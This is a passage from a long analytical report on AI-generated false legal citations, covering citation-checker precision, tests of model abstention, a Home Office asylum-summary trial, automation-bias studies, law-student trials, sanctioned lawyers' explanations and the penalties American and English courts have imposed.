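P = F1 × R / (2R − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

The paper itself reports a precision of 40.8% for GPT-5. It counts flagged passages, each of which may be a case number, a quotation or a statement of what a court decided. A flag is correct if the passage contains the planted error or lies within it. About six in ten of the passages GPT-5 flagged therefore had nothing wrong with them, as far as the researchers knew. Claude Code was more selective, with a precision of 76.1% and a recall of 62.8%.

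Precision also depends on how common false citations are. They make up about 25% of the benchmark. If the test portion has the same share and each alarm concerns a different citation, then roughly 246 of every 1,000 citations would be false, and GPT-5 would catch 208 of them. Since 41% of its alarms were right, it would also have flagged about 301 of the 754 genuine citations, or 40%. If false citations were rarer, GPT-5 would catch fewer of them but still flag 40% of the genuine ones, so a smaller share of its alarms would be right.

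| Share of citations that are false | Precision, GPT-5 agent | Precision, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (the benchmark) | 41% | 76% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1's drafts) | 13% | 41% |
| 1.23% (best mid-2024 model) | 3% | 11% |

In a 20-citation brief at the 6.57% rate, the GPT-5 agent would flag about nine citations, one of them correctly. Claude Code would flag two, and on average slightly less than one would be correct. A lawyer could easily check two flagged citations, but checking nine would be much of the work of checking the whole brief by hand.

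The lower rows probably understate the checkers' precision. The 6.57% and 1.23% error rates count only non-existent cases and mismatched names, but the checkers also look for three other kinds of error, so they would have more to find. A tool with full access to Westlaw should also raise fewer false alarms. Even so, precision would still be lower when errors are rare, and it will fall further as drafting models improve. Customers will rarely check documents with as many errors as a test full of planted ones, so the precision a vendor advertises from such a test will usually be higher than what they get.

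### When no authority exists

Demir tested whether models abstain when the right authority is missing, using passages from American judgments that cite a case and state what it decided. Demir removed that statement from each passage and asked the model to pick it out of five candidates. The model could always choose a sixth option, that none of the candidates was right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir replaced the correct statement among the candidates with a similar one from another case.

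Six ordinary language models picked a wrong statement in 38% to 86% of the passages that had no correct one. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, an older model, did worst. Demir also tested four "decision models", a type of system introduced in September 2026 that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong statement 30% of the time, but it abstained on 26% of the passages with a correct statement, compared with 4% for Gemini.

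Using two systems together reduced the errors. In one part of the test, Gemini alone gave a wrong answer for 18.4% of all passages. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed, wrong answers fell to 9.4% and the share of correct answers barely changed. But the share of passages sent to a person even though the right answer was there rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The extra reviews are worthwhile if a wrong citation could lead to a sanction and an unnecessary review takes a few minutes, although nobody has measured how the two compare in practice.

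The 18.4% figure depends on Demir's decision to remove the right answer from 31% of the passages, and nobody knows how often lawyers ask for authority that does not exist. Demir also used mostly small, cheap models at low reasoning settings and explicitly gave them the option to abstain. A lawyer who just asks for supporting cases does not give the model that option. Adding it to the prompt may not help much, since in *LegalCiteBench* instructions to admit uncertainty reduced some fabrication but did not make the citations more accurate.

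People without lawyers probably get worse results than any of these tests suggest. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that legal benchmarks give models questions that experts have already tidied up. A self-represented litigant may leave out an important fact, bury it in a long story or start from a mistaken idea of the law. Three models performed worse when Lou and Shin altered exam questions to resemble such requests. Even the Princeton prompts, which are based on real filings, list the facts in numbered points under clear headings. Das and colleagues also found high hallucination rates for questions that contained a false assumption, which people with no legal training are likely to ask.

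### Summaries of asylum interviews

Governments have published much less testing of this kind. One exception is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), which covers two tools that the British government tried in 2024. One uses a language model to summarise asylum interviews, whose transcripts can exceed 50 pages. Caseworkers use the summary to get to know a case, but must still make the decision themselves.

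Technical specialists reviewed every summary before any caseworker saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information. Caseworkers with the remaining summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of about a third. In a sample of decisions, quality was similar in both groups.

The quality result offers limited reassurance because the specialists had already removed the 9% of summaries they judged faulty. The trial doesn't show whether caseworkers would have noticed the errors in those summaries, which they would have to do if the Home Office introduced the tool without a specialist reading every summary. If it keeps the specialists, the time they spend reading should be subtracted from the 23 minutes saved.

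The summaries had no references to show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers left them out to keep the trial simple, and some caseworkers said this limited how much time they saved. Without references, a caseworker who doubts a statement has to search the transcript for it. To check for omissions, the caseworker has to read the whole interview, as Stephen Aarons needed to read the trial record in New Mexico. In the survey after the first phase, about six of the 26 respondents (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

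*Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a policy paper by the British digital rights group Open Rights Group, objects that the 9% figure does not show which applicants the errors affected. If the model did worse on interviews conducted through an interpreter, for example, the average would not reveal it. The Home Office acknowledged that the trial was too small to test fully for differences between groups.

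The other tool searches the government's information on applicants' home countries and gives references. In the survey, 79% of users were confident that its answers accurately reflected the official documents and 5% were not, but the published evaluation gives no error rate from an independent check of those answers. Open Rights Group says on its website that all asylum decision-makers can now use the search tool. In an undated answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a minister said the Home Office had not yet put the summary tool into operation.

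## Studies of the people who are supposed to check

In the Home Office trial, specialists removed the faulty summaries before caseworkers saw them, so the trial couldn't show whether caseworkers would notice the errors. To test that, researchers have to leave some errors in. When psychologists did this with pilots in the 1990s, some pilots followed a computer's warning even when their other instruments contradicted it, a tendency called automation bias.

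The bias can lead a person to make an error of commission by acting on a wrong output, for example by filing an invented case, or an error of omission by failing to notice something the output didn't mention. If a summary of an asylum interview leaves out the applicant's account of torture, the caseworker may never ask about it. A lawyer can miss the precedent that defeats her argument because the model did not list it. The five types of false citation described earlier don't include omissions, so a brief could be free of all five and still lack the most important case.

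### Officials who received doubtful advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2021) tested for automation bias, which would lead people to follow an algorithm's prediction more often than a human expert's. They ran two experiments in the Netherlands and added a third for the version published in 2023. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence in front of them. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no significant difference in how often the two groups followed it among the 605 people in the first experiment or the 904 in the second. They also found no automation bias among the 1,345 civil servants in the third.

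The experiments would have found no automation bias if participants had trusted the algorithm and the expert equally, even if they trusted both too much. That possibility matters for the court cases because LoDuca, the solicitor in *Ayinde* and two of the Butler Snow partners all relied on a colleague.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had just brought down the Dutch government, had made them more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but nobody had tested a similar group before the scandal.

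Dutch police officers were selective in a similar way. *'Just like I thought'* describes an experiment with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust. This selectivity would tend to filter out bad advice when an officer's instincts are sound, but it would also tend to make a prejudiced officer reject good advice.

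Lawyers who ask a language model for supporting cases may be especially prone to this habit, because the answer nearly always favors their side. Schwartz wanted cases for an argument he had already chosen, and ChatGPT supplied them. The one-sided errors in the West Midlands Police report fit the same pattern.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, most of whom worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested people on decisions closer to their own jobs in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended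 on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" model that took both into account and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not measurably change how often people followed the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues found that they followed it in 55% of cases, whether or not the model was biased. Tossing a coin between two applicants would match the recommendation about half the time, so people were far from following it blindly. The professionals often overruled the models, but their choices did not remove the generic model's discrimination. The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, as Germans tended to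 prefer Germans and Italians tended to prefer Italians.

The participants also had a financial reason to accept biased advice. In the researchers' own tests of the hiring task, the generic model was right about 91% of the time and the fair one about 85%. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. A reviewer can therefore recognise a problem and still have a reason to let it pass, as can a lawyer whose argument depends on the citation she ought to check.

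Officials describe a more balanced use of such tools. In Snow's interviews for *From satisficing to artificing*, most frontline officials said they combined an algorithm's advice with their own judgement, some said they ignored it, and few said they deferred to it. The interviews help explain why officials dislike a tool, but they probably understate deference, because people may not notice it in themselves or may not want to admit it.

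### Law students who wrote with AI

The officials in these experiments judged a prediction or a recommendation, while lawyers have to judge pages of prose. The closest evidence on lawyers comes from randomised trials in which law students wrote with or without AI.

In the first of these studies, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and graded the results without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

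Schwarcz then led a second trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, with newer tools. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), 127 students from two law schools took part. They did six tasks using OpenAI's o1-preview, a retrieval-based legal product called Vincent AI, or no AI. Both tools improved quality in four of the six tasks. Minnesota Law's *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Trusted to Get the Work Done?* reports productivity gains of 34% to 140%.

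The trial also counted hallucinations in the students' work. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), the rate with Vincent AI was about the same as without AI, while o1-preview added new hallucinations. The students using o1-preview therefore left in at least some of its hallucinations. The Vincent AI result could mean that students caught its errors or that there were fewer to catch.

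A third Minnesota trial, published in April 2026, tested whether people who let AI write the first draft still understand the subject. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, describes the trial in detail. About 100 students had up to 75 minutes to write a memo explaining a legal rule from five supplied sources, and only some of them could use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the students then answered six questions without the sources or AI, and spent up to an hour applying the rule to new facts, again without AI.

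The students who started with AI did no worse on the questions and did better on the second memo, though the researchers had expected them to understand less. Drafting with AI does not necessarily leave someone unable to judge the result, at least when they have the sources and time to read them.

Finally, all the students had 20 minutes to revise their second memo with Gemini, and many of the memos got slightly worse. By then the students had spent more than two hours on the subject and were revising their own work, so they should have been well placed to reject bad changes. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or under artificially tight time limits. Rollo did a similar task in *Leiske v. Kidd* when he used an AI tool to condense his arguments.

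None of these trials planted false citations in a well-written brief and counted how many the reader found. No published experiment seems to have done this with practising lawyers. A direct test of Gultekin-Várkonyi's argument about fluent prose would have to give reviewers the same errors in fluent and in clumsy text.

### What sanctioned lawyers told the courts

Judges often order lawyers to explain false citations, and the replies are a large body of written evidence about how checks fail in practice. In September 2025, 404 Media published a selection of them in *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. The reporters started with Charlotin's register and obtained court records from dozens of American cases. They also contacted sanctioned lawyers, but very few responded.

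The lawyers blamed illness, bereavement, deadlines and computer trouble, but most often they blamed their assistants. A lawyer in Indiana who had three days to file a brief gave it to a paralegal and said he had no time to review the draft carefully. A lawyer in Florida with no experience of appeals took one for free and hired a freelance paralegal at his own expense. He read and finalised the draft, then filed it without checking the authorities it cited. He said he had not realised that it contained AI-generated text.

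Some lawyers described a check that had gone wrong. Lawyers in Michigan said they normally verified everything, but lost their internet connection while assembling about 1,500 pages of exhibits before a midnight deadline. A lawyer in Louisiana said she had verified the citations with Westlaw Precision, and realised only later that it included AI-assisted research. If so, she may have used one AI tool to check another's output. The court couldn't confirm this because it didn't have her research history. She said she couldn't provide it because the lawyer who had produced the citations was suspended.

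People who write to a judge to avoid a penalty will choose the most forgivable explanation. Few would admit that they skipped the check because they expected nobody to notice. A lawyer in Hawaii whom a court had fined $100 was more candid, telling 404 Media that nearly every lawyer used AI to some degree and that it was a problem only for those who got caught.

Judges do not always believe lawyers' explanations. WYSU (2026) describes a lawyer who denied using AI and told the justices he had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that later malfunctioned. The justices were not convinced and referred him for discipline. In North Carolina, Renfer gave a similar excuse, that he had filed an "unfinalized draft", but abandoned it under questioning.

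The reasons are therefore weak evidence, but the admissions that accompany them are stronger. Several lawyers admitted that they had read the draft without checking the cases it cited. They had little reason to invent this, because checking was their duty and the admission hurts them.

Automation bias may be the wrong name for some of these failures. The Florida lawyer, if he is telling the truth, thought a paralegal had written the text, so he cannot have trusted it because a machine wrote it. The K&L Gates lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* did not know about the AI either. Warnings that AI is unreliable would not have helped them much unless they had also routinely asked where a draft came from.

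Pfefferkorn has more sympathy for the excuses. She points out that heavy caseloads, unreliable colleagues and family illness caused mistakes long before AI, and that lawyers in small offices use AI partly to relieve the same pressures. The lawyers most tempted to use AI may therefore have the least time to check its output.

### What checking costs a public defender

*How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (Cheong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is based on interviews with 17 Americans: 16 current or former public defenders, who represent people too poor to pay for a lawyer, and an investigator. They had no sanction to avoid, although lawyers discussing their professional duties still have reputations to protect. All 17 insisted that a person must verify AI output. But ten of them had not used AI for work, so the answers partly describe intentions rather than practice.

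More than half found the tools' output unhelpful or unreliable. One said that if he asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence, the commercial research tools might give a reasonable-sounding answer with a citation, but the cited case often would not support it. Another asked about the standard for ordering a mistrial and received a case in which there had been a mistrial, but the decision concerned a later trial. Checking a database to confirm that the cited case exists would not catch either error.

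Lawyers also have unequal access to tools for checking. One lawyer who takes on public defence work alone could not afford Westlaw and relied on Fastcase, a database that comes free with state bar membership.

Sixteen of the 17 were keen to use AI on evidence, because police cameras and recorded phone calls produce more material than they can watch or listen to. Cheong and colleagues say that verifying the citations in a motion might take two hours, whereas confirming that software has found every important event in 200 hours of video could mean watching all of it. They therefore think a general instruction to verify all AI output offers little guidance.

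Some defenders described a quicker method, which is to search an AI transcript for a word and then play the recording at that point. This exposes words the software got wrong there, but it cannot find a passage the software left out or places where it misheard the search word itself. Several defenders therefore said they would still watch the recordings themselves, especially as a case progressed. One expected colleagues under time pressure to be tempted to accept AI output unchecked, and wanted regulation to require a human check.

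### Three citations out of twenty

A busy supervisor may compromise by checking only a few citations. Suppose that one of the 20 citations in a brief is false and she picks three at random. The chance that she picks the false one is 3/20, or 15%. If *f* citations are false and she checks *n*, her chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(20 − f, n) / C(20, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

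| False citations among the 20 | Chance of finding one by checking 3 | Chance of finding one by checking 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 89% |
| 5 | 60% | 98% |

Spot checks work better when a brief contains several false citations, as it often will if errors cluster. If only one of 20 citations is false, a supervisor would have to check 19 of them to have a 95% chance of catching it.

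Three genuine citations should change her opinion very little. If she began by thinking there was an even chance that the brief contained one false citation and otherwise none, the chance after a clean sample is

(0.5 × 0.85) / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5) ≈ 46%

She has done some checking, found nothing wrong and reduced the risk by four percentage points. Many people would probably feel much more reassured than that reduction justifies, and a supervisor who tells the court or a client that she "checked the citations" may pass on the false confidence.

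In practice, reviewers also rarely pick their samples at random. A reviewer who looks up the cases she recognises will do worse than 15%, because models are least likely to invent famous cases. Starting with unfamiliar cases that seem to fit the argument perfectly should work better.

All these figures assume that checking a citation always reveals whether it is false, but a database lookup cannot catch an invented holding attributed to a real case. If each lookup takes one minute, the supervisor can look up all 20 citations in 20 minutes and has little reason to sample. If reading the relevant part of an opinion takes 20 minutes, doing so for all 20 takes nearly seven hours. These times are illustrative, but they explain why someone might look up every citation and not read the opinions.

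A Texas lawyer whose clerk had used AI without his knowledge told the court about a rule that makes it easier to check citations against a draft. According to 404 Media, anyone who helps him draft a document must now give him a printout of each cited case with the relevant passage marked. The assistant has to open the case and find the passage, and the lawyer can compare it with the draft in a few minutes. He would still have to make sure the printout came from a legal database, since the excerpts LoDuca gave the court in *Mata* came from ChatGPT. A marked passage can also mislead if another part of the opinion qualifies it.

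### Whether oversight rules ask for the impossible

Many governments respond to the risks of algorithms by requiring an official to review the output. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they make matters worse. The policies assume that officials can tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Green's argument starts from experiments in which people could not do this reliably, following wrong recommendations and overriding right ones.

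Green also objects that a reviewer who can't do the job still makes the system look safe. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm because an official has the final say, then blame the official when the algorithm goes wrong. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers unlawfully lost their payments even though an official was involved in each decision. In *Leiske*, the judge excused the firm because of its safeguards, although the required human review had failed.

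The evidence is discouraging for explanations, which are often proposed, along with training, as a way to improve reviewers. Explanations did not affect the Dutch officers' trust, and the personnel and banking professionals followed biased advice even when shown how each characteristic counted. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes another experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and repeated practice.

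The same article defends oversight in some settings, citing several examples: human operators have taken control of autonomous cars in time, child welfare workers have corrected bad algorithmic advice, and millions of users have easily spotted ChatGPT's factual errors. The last example is less reassuring after the court cases, because nobody can count the errors that users missed.

A stronger reply is that review can work if the reviewer has enough time, information from outside the system, and the authority to reject the work. Avianca's lawyers had all three, but the paralegal who checked a partner's brief in *Leiske* had little authority to reject it. Reviewers who can overturn individual decisions may still leave the system unchanged, as happened when tribunal members overturned individual Robodebt debts.

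Green's argument is hard to dismiss because those conditions cost money. An agency often buys software so that officials can spend less time on each file, and much of that saving disappears if every official has to gather independent evidence and reconsider the case. Without that work, the agency is relying on the quick approval that Green criticises.

Green's argument applies less well to invented citations, because a lawyer can look up a case, while an official reviewing a prediction that someone will commit fraud cannot yet know whether it is right. Most of the sanctioned lawyers could have met a duty to check every citation, and they failed mainly because they did not try. Judging whether a 50-page interview has been summarised fairly, or whether software has missed something in 200 hours of video, is much closer to the task Green has in mind.

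Walter (2023) concludes from similar research that governments should use human monitors only where evidence shows that they prevent harm in the particular case. Green would go further and require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and then win public approval through a democratic process. The Home Office's trial of AI summaries would not yet meet the evidence requirement, because it did not test whether caseworkers notice errors.

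## Sanctions and other consequences compared

Few of the lawyers described so far lost much money. In December 2025, the federal ruling *Gardner v. Combs* put the usual American fine for citing AI-invented cases at $1,000 to $6,000. That month, judges in Oregon and Illinois imposed far larger penalties. By the end of March 2026, other judges had suspended a lawyer and ruled against a company in a lawsuit because of what its lawyer had filed.

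### The largest American penalties

Joanne Couvrette sued two of her brothers in Oregon over the family's winery. Her lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, practised in California, so he needed an Oregon lawyer, Timothy Murphy, to appear alongside him. Between January and May 2025 Brigandi filed three briefs that cited 15 non-existent cases, six of them after the brothers' lawyers had pointed out the first two. He then filed amended briefs without the false cases. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*, Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up because the new versions still misstated the law.

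Clarke calculated the amount using rates from the state's Court of Appeals. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (Lagesen, 2025), that court had ordered a lawyer to pay $2,000, based on $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. At those rates, Brigandi's 15 false citations and eight false quotations came to (15 × $500) + (8 × $1,000) = $15,500.

Clarke doubted that a fixed price would deter anyone, since "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", according to *Oregon AI Sanction*, a guide by the legal data company Vaquill AI that quotes him. He therefore added $94,704 of the brothers' legal fees, of which Brigandi owed 85% and Murphy 15%, bringing the total to just over $110,000. He also dismissed Couvrette's claims permanently, partly because the evidence suggested that she had used AI to draft the briefs herself. By June 2026 Brigandi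 had not paid the $15,500, and in July he told the court that he had never used AI.

In New York, Steven Feldman represented Affable Avenue, a company accused of trademark infringement. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited in his June 2025 brief did not exist. When the judge demanded an explanation, he sent a letter about the scribes of ancient Assyria that included a quotation falsely attributed to *Mata v. Avianca*. The quoted words came from an article about the risks of ChatGPT on the website of the law firm Goldberg Segalla. While waiting for his hearing, he filed another brief that cited another non-existent case.

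On 5 February 2026 Judge Failla entered a default judgment against Affable, which lost without a decision on its defence. Courts weigh five factors before ending a case this way, according to her opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*: bad faith, harm to others, a pattern of misconduct, whether the lawyer corrected it, and the risk of more. All five counted against Feldman. Failla also relied on the rule that a lawyer's acts bind the client. She wrote that she had considered lesser sanctions, but did not explain why removing Feldman from the case, as Judge Manasco had removed the Butler Snow partners, would not have been enough. Affable's remaining option is presumably to sue him for malpractice, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings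 Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that Failla later ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had exposed the false citations.

Goldberg Segalla was itself in trouble by then over a motion it had filed in March 2025. The firm had defended the Chicago Housing Authority against the families of two children with brain damage from lead paint, and lost a $24 million verdict. Its motion asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict and cited an invented case, *Mack v. Anderson*, on the main dispute about evidence. According to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority* (2025), Larry Mason, the partner who had signed the motion, told Judge Thomas Cushing three times in July that the problem was a single case, but the judge later counted fourteen misrepresented authorities in the motion.

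Cushing accepted that the families' lawyer had spent 59.5 hours on the problem and that $1,000 an hour was a fair rate. Mason had to pay $10,000 of the resulting $59,500 and the firm the other $49,500. The judge also struck out the section arguing that the jury had awarded too much, so the client could no longer make that argument in his court. Because the verdict was $24 million, this may have been the costliest part of the order, although the argument might have failed anyway.

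In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned the lawyers Van Irion and Russ Egli for their briefs in a dispute over a fireworks show. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, Judge Bush found that they had misrepresented the record as well as the law. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) counts more than two dozen false or misrepresented citations. Each lawyer had to pay $15,000, and together they owed the other side's legal fees and double its court costs. The judges did not decide whether AI was responsible for the errors.

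A month earlier, the Fifth Circuit fined Heather Hersh only $2,500. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) lists 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in her brief. At Oregon's rate of $1,000 per invented quotation, the fine for the quotations alone would have been $16,000. Hersh blamed summaries on free legal websites, but the judges checked the summaries and found none of the false passages.

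Suspensions are rarer. In *Rivera v. Triad Properties*, a federal judge in Alabama barred a lawyer from practising in the district for three months and ordered him and his firm to pay over $47,000 in fees, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, the Ninth Circuit suspended a lawyer from practising before it for six months. In 2023, a Colorado disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days, after he blamed an intern for ChatGPT's errors. None of these orders disbarred anyone. A judge can bar a lawyer from his or her own court, but only state authorities can take away a licence. Another Alabama judge recommended that the state authorities find a lawyer incompetent to practise.

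### Who paid, and what happened to the client or citizen

| Case | Who erred | Who paid | Other consequences | Client or citizen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | Two lawyers | They and their firm, $5,000 | Letters to the client and judges | Lost because he had sued too late |
| *Lacey* | Lawyers at two firms | The firms, $31,100 | Loss of the brief | Did not get the disclosure requested |
| *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* | A barrister and two solicitors | Barrister and law centre in *Ayinde*, £2,000 each | Referral to regulators | No direct loss reported |
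| *Johnson v. Dunn* | Three partners | Nobody | Reprimand, removal, bar referral | Lost three of his lawyers |
| *Jordan* | Partner who used ChatGPT; partner who signed | Signer, $10,000; firm, $49,500 | First partner lost her job | Lost two sections of its motion |
| *Couvrette* | Brigandi, Murphy and probably the client | Brigandi, $95,999; Murphy, $14,206 | Notice to the state bar | Lost her claims permanently |
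| *Flycatcher* | One lawyer | Lawyer, nearly $39,000 | None reported | Lost by default |
| *Whiting* | Two lawyers | $15,000 each, plus fees and double costs | Possible discipline | Lost the appeals in a separate ruling |
| *Fletcher* | One lawyer | Lawyer, $2,500 | None reported | Her side had already won the appeal |
| *Rivera* | One lawyer | Lawyer and firm, over $47,000 | Suspension and removal | Had to find another firm |
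| *Leiske* | Senior partner | Partner, $2,500 | None | Won the fee dispute |
| *Fivehouse* | Government lawyer | Nobody | Reprimand and loss of his job | Had to expose the errors himself |
| KMG Wires | Tax officer | Nobody reported | Court cancelled the assessment | Faced a new assessment |
| West Midlands Police | Officers and staff | Nobody | Chief constable retired; misconduct investigation | Visiting fans missed the match |
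| Deloitte's Australian report | Consultants | Firm, the last instalment of its fee | Corrected report | No direct effect reported |
| South Africa's AI policy | Officials | Nobody reported | Withdrawal | Longer wait for a policy |
| Robodebt | Officials and ministers | Taxpayers, A$112 million and later A$475 million, besides refunds | Conduct and corruption findings | Refunds and compensation |
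| MiDAS | State agency | Taxpayers, $20 million, besides refunds | End of automatic findings | Refunds and compensation |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Officials, courts and Parliament | Taxpayers, at least €30,000 per recognised parent | Government resigned | Many still waiting in 2025 |

### What makes a penalty larger

The number of false citations explains little about the size of the penalty. Danielle Malaty, the partner who used ChatGPT in *Jordan*, had filed about twelve invalid citations in another lawsuit. The day before her firm appeared in front of Cushing, another judge in the same county fined her $10 for them, and she also agreed to pay her opponent's fees. Oregon's appeals court does set fines per citation, but in March 2026 it reduced a fine of at least $16,500 to $10,000 because the lawyer had explained the errors in detail and changed his office's procedures. His staff had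 found few supporting cases on Westlaw and Lexis, then copied what looked like legitimate analysis from ordinary search engines, according to ABA Journal's *Opinion fining lawyer $10,000 for citing hallucinated cases*.

Courts give more weight to repetition. Failla called Feldman's continuing pattern a significant reason for the default judgment. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs took less than 12 hours to answer the court's order about fake citations, and that the court dismissed the petition because their declaration cited at least four more. A past sanction can also count against a lawyer in another court. According to Calvert, a Massachusetts judge refused in May 2026 to let T. Michael Morgan appear in a case because of a 2025 sanction in Wyoming, where he had been fined only $1,000.

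The most consistent aggravating factor is a false account given after the error is discovered. Cushing considered Goldberg Segalla's conduct after discovery the most serious misconduct in the case. The Fifth Circuit said it would probably have punished Hersh less if she had been forthcoming, and the Ninth Circuit said its six-month suspension was so severe because of a repeated lack of candour. Lawyers who admit their errors can avoid sanctions. Mealey's *Attorney’s Remedies Are Sufficient To Avoid AI Misuse Sanctions, Judge Says* (2025) reports that a federal judge in Oregon did not sanction a lawyer who took responsibility and whose side gave up the related legal fees.

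Denial also increases a fee award, because the award covers the hours the other side spends proving what was denied. A Texas bankruptcy judge awarded $29,877 for 44.6 hours of such work. If a lawyer withdraws a brief on the first day, there is little to reimburse. The size of an award is a poor measure of how badly the judge thought someone had behaved, because it partly depends on the opponent's hourly rate and persistence.

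The rule about candour has clear exceptions. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, Reeves admitted using ChatGPT when the court demanded an explanation, and was still removed from the case. Hersh misled three appeal judges and paid $2,500. Some judges do very little. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes two rulings from the same day in July 2026. In one, a Michigan judge let off a government lawyer who had cited a non-existent case. In the other, two of three Seventh Circuit judges only reminded a lawyer to be careful, while the third, who had found "an astonishing number" of errors, wanted sanctions.

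### When a firm or local lawyer shares the liability

Malaty paid nothing in *Jordan* because the Illinois rule applies to whoever signs a document, and she had not signed. Mason argued that he could not have been expected to check more than 50 cases. Cushing had some sympathy, but thought a reasonable inquiry would at least include reading a newly discovered, favourable case on the central dispute. Illinois courts disagree about whether the rule makes a firm liable, but Cushing did not have to decide because Goldberg Segalla had accepted responsibility.

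Federal Rule 11, like the Delaware version in *Leiske*, normally makes a firm share responsibility for its lawyers' violations. A New York appeals court divided the liability instead, ordering a lawyer to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500, according to Loudon (2026). In *Lacey*, Wilner penalised only the firms. Making the firm pay gives it a reason to organise proper checks, which a fine on one employee might not. Excusing a firm because of its policy, as in *Leiske*, weakens that incentive.

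Local counsel can be faulted for citation errors in briefs they did not write. Murphy said he had neither written nor signed Brigandi's briefs. Clarke agreed that a local lawyer does not ordinarily have to verify a colleague's citations, but Oregon's federal court requires "meaningful" participation, and Murphy had chosen to exercise no oversight. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that a local lawyer had broken professional rules but spared him a $3,000 sanction. The lawyer had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for it.

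### Clients and people without lawyers

A client can lose much more than the lawyer is fined. In California, a lawyer paid $250 for invented citations in a motion to approve a settlement over employees' wages, and the judge also struck out the motion, which delayed the settlement (Maatman, Noelle and Underwood, 2026, *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement*). Fines generally go to the court or a fund, and fee awards go to the other side, so the client gets nothing. In *Enterprise v. Shvo* (2024), a New York court at least specified that the lawyer must pay his opponents' fees "with no charge to the former clients".

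Rule 11 forbids judges to fine a represented client for a baseless legal argument, which is why Clarke ordered no payment from Couvrette. Self-represented litigants have no such protection, but judges are often milder with them and may issue a warning or strike out the document. In *Andre v. Warden*, Oliver admonished a prisoner, who also lost his motion. A Mississippi judge, however, made a self-represented plaintiff pay what Amazon had spent responding to his invented citations.

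This leniency is reasonable for people with no legal training, but a warning that comes with the loss of a motion may hurt them more than a $2,500 fine hurts a partner in a large firm. Lawyers who represent themselves can't use lack of training as an excuse. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that the Tenth Circuit fined Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer suing an airline on her own behalf, $1,000 and notified her disciplinary authority.

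### Fines in America, referrals in England

English judges have different powers. In *Ayinde*, the High Court listed public admonition, costs orders, striking out a case, referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings and referral to the police. The list does not include an ordinary fine for a careless lawyer. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs, and the High Court then left any further punishment to their regulators.

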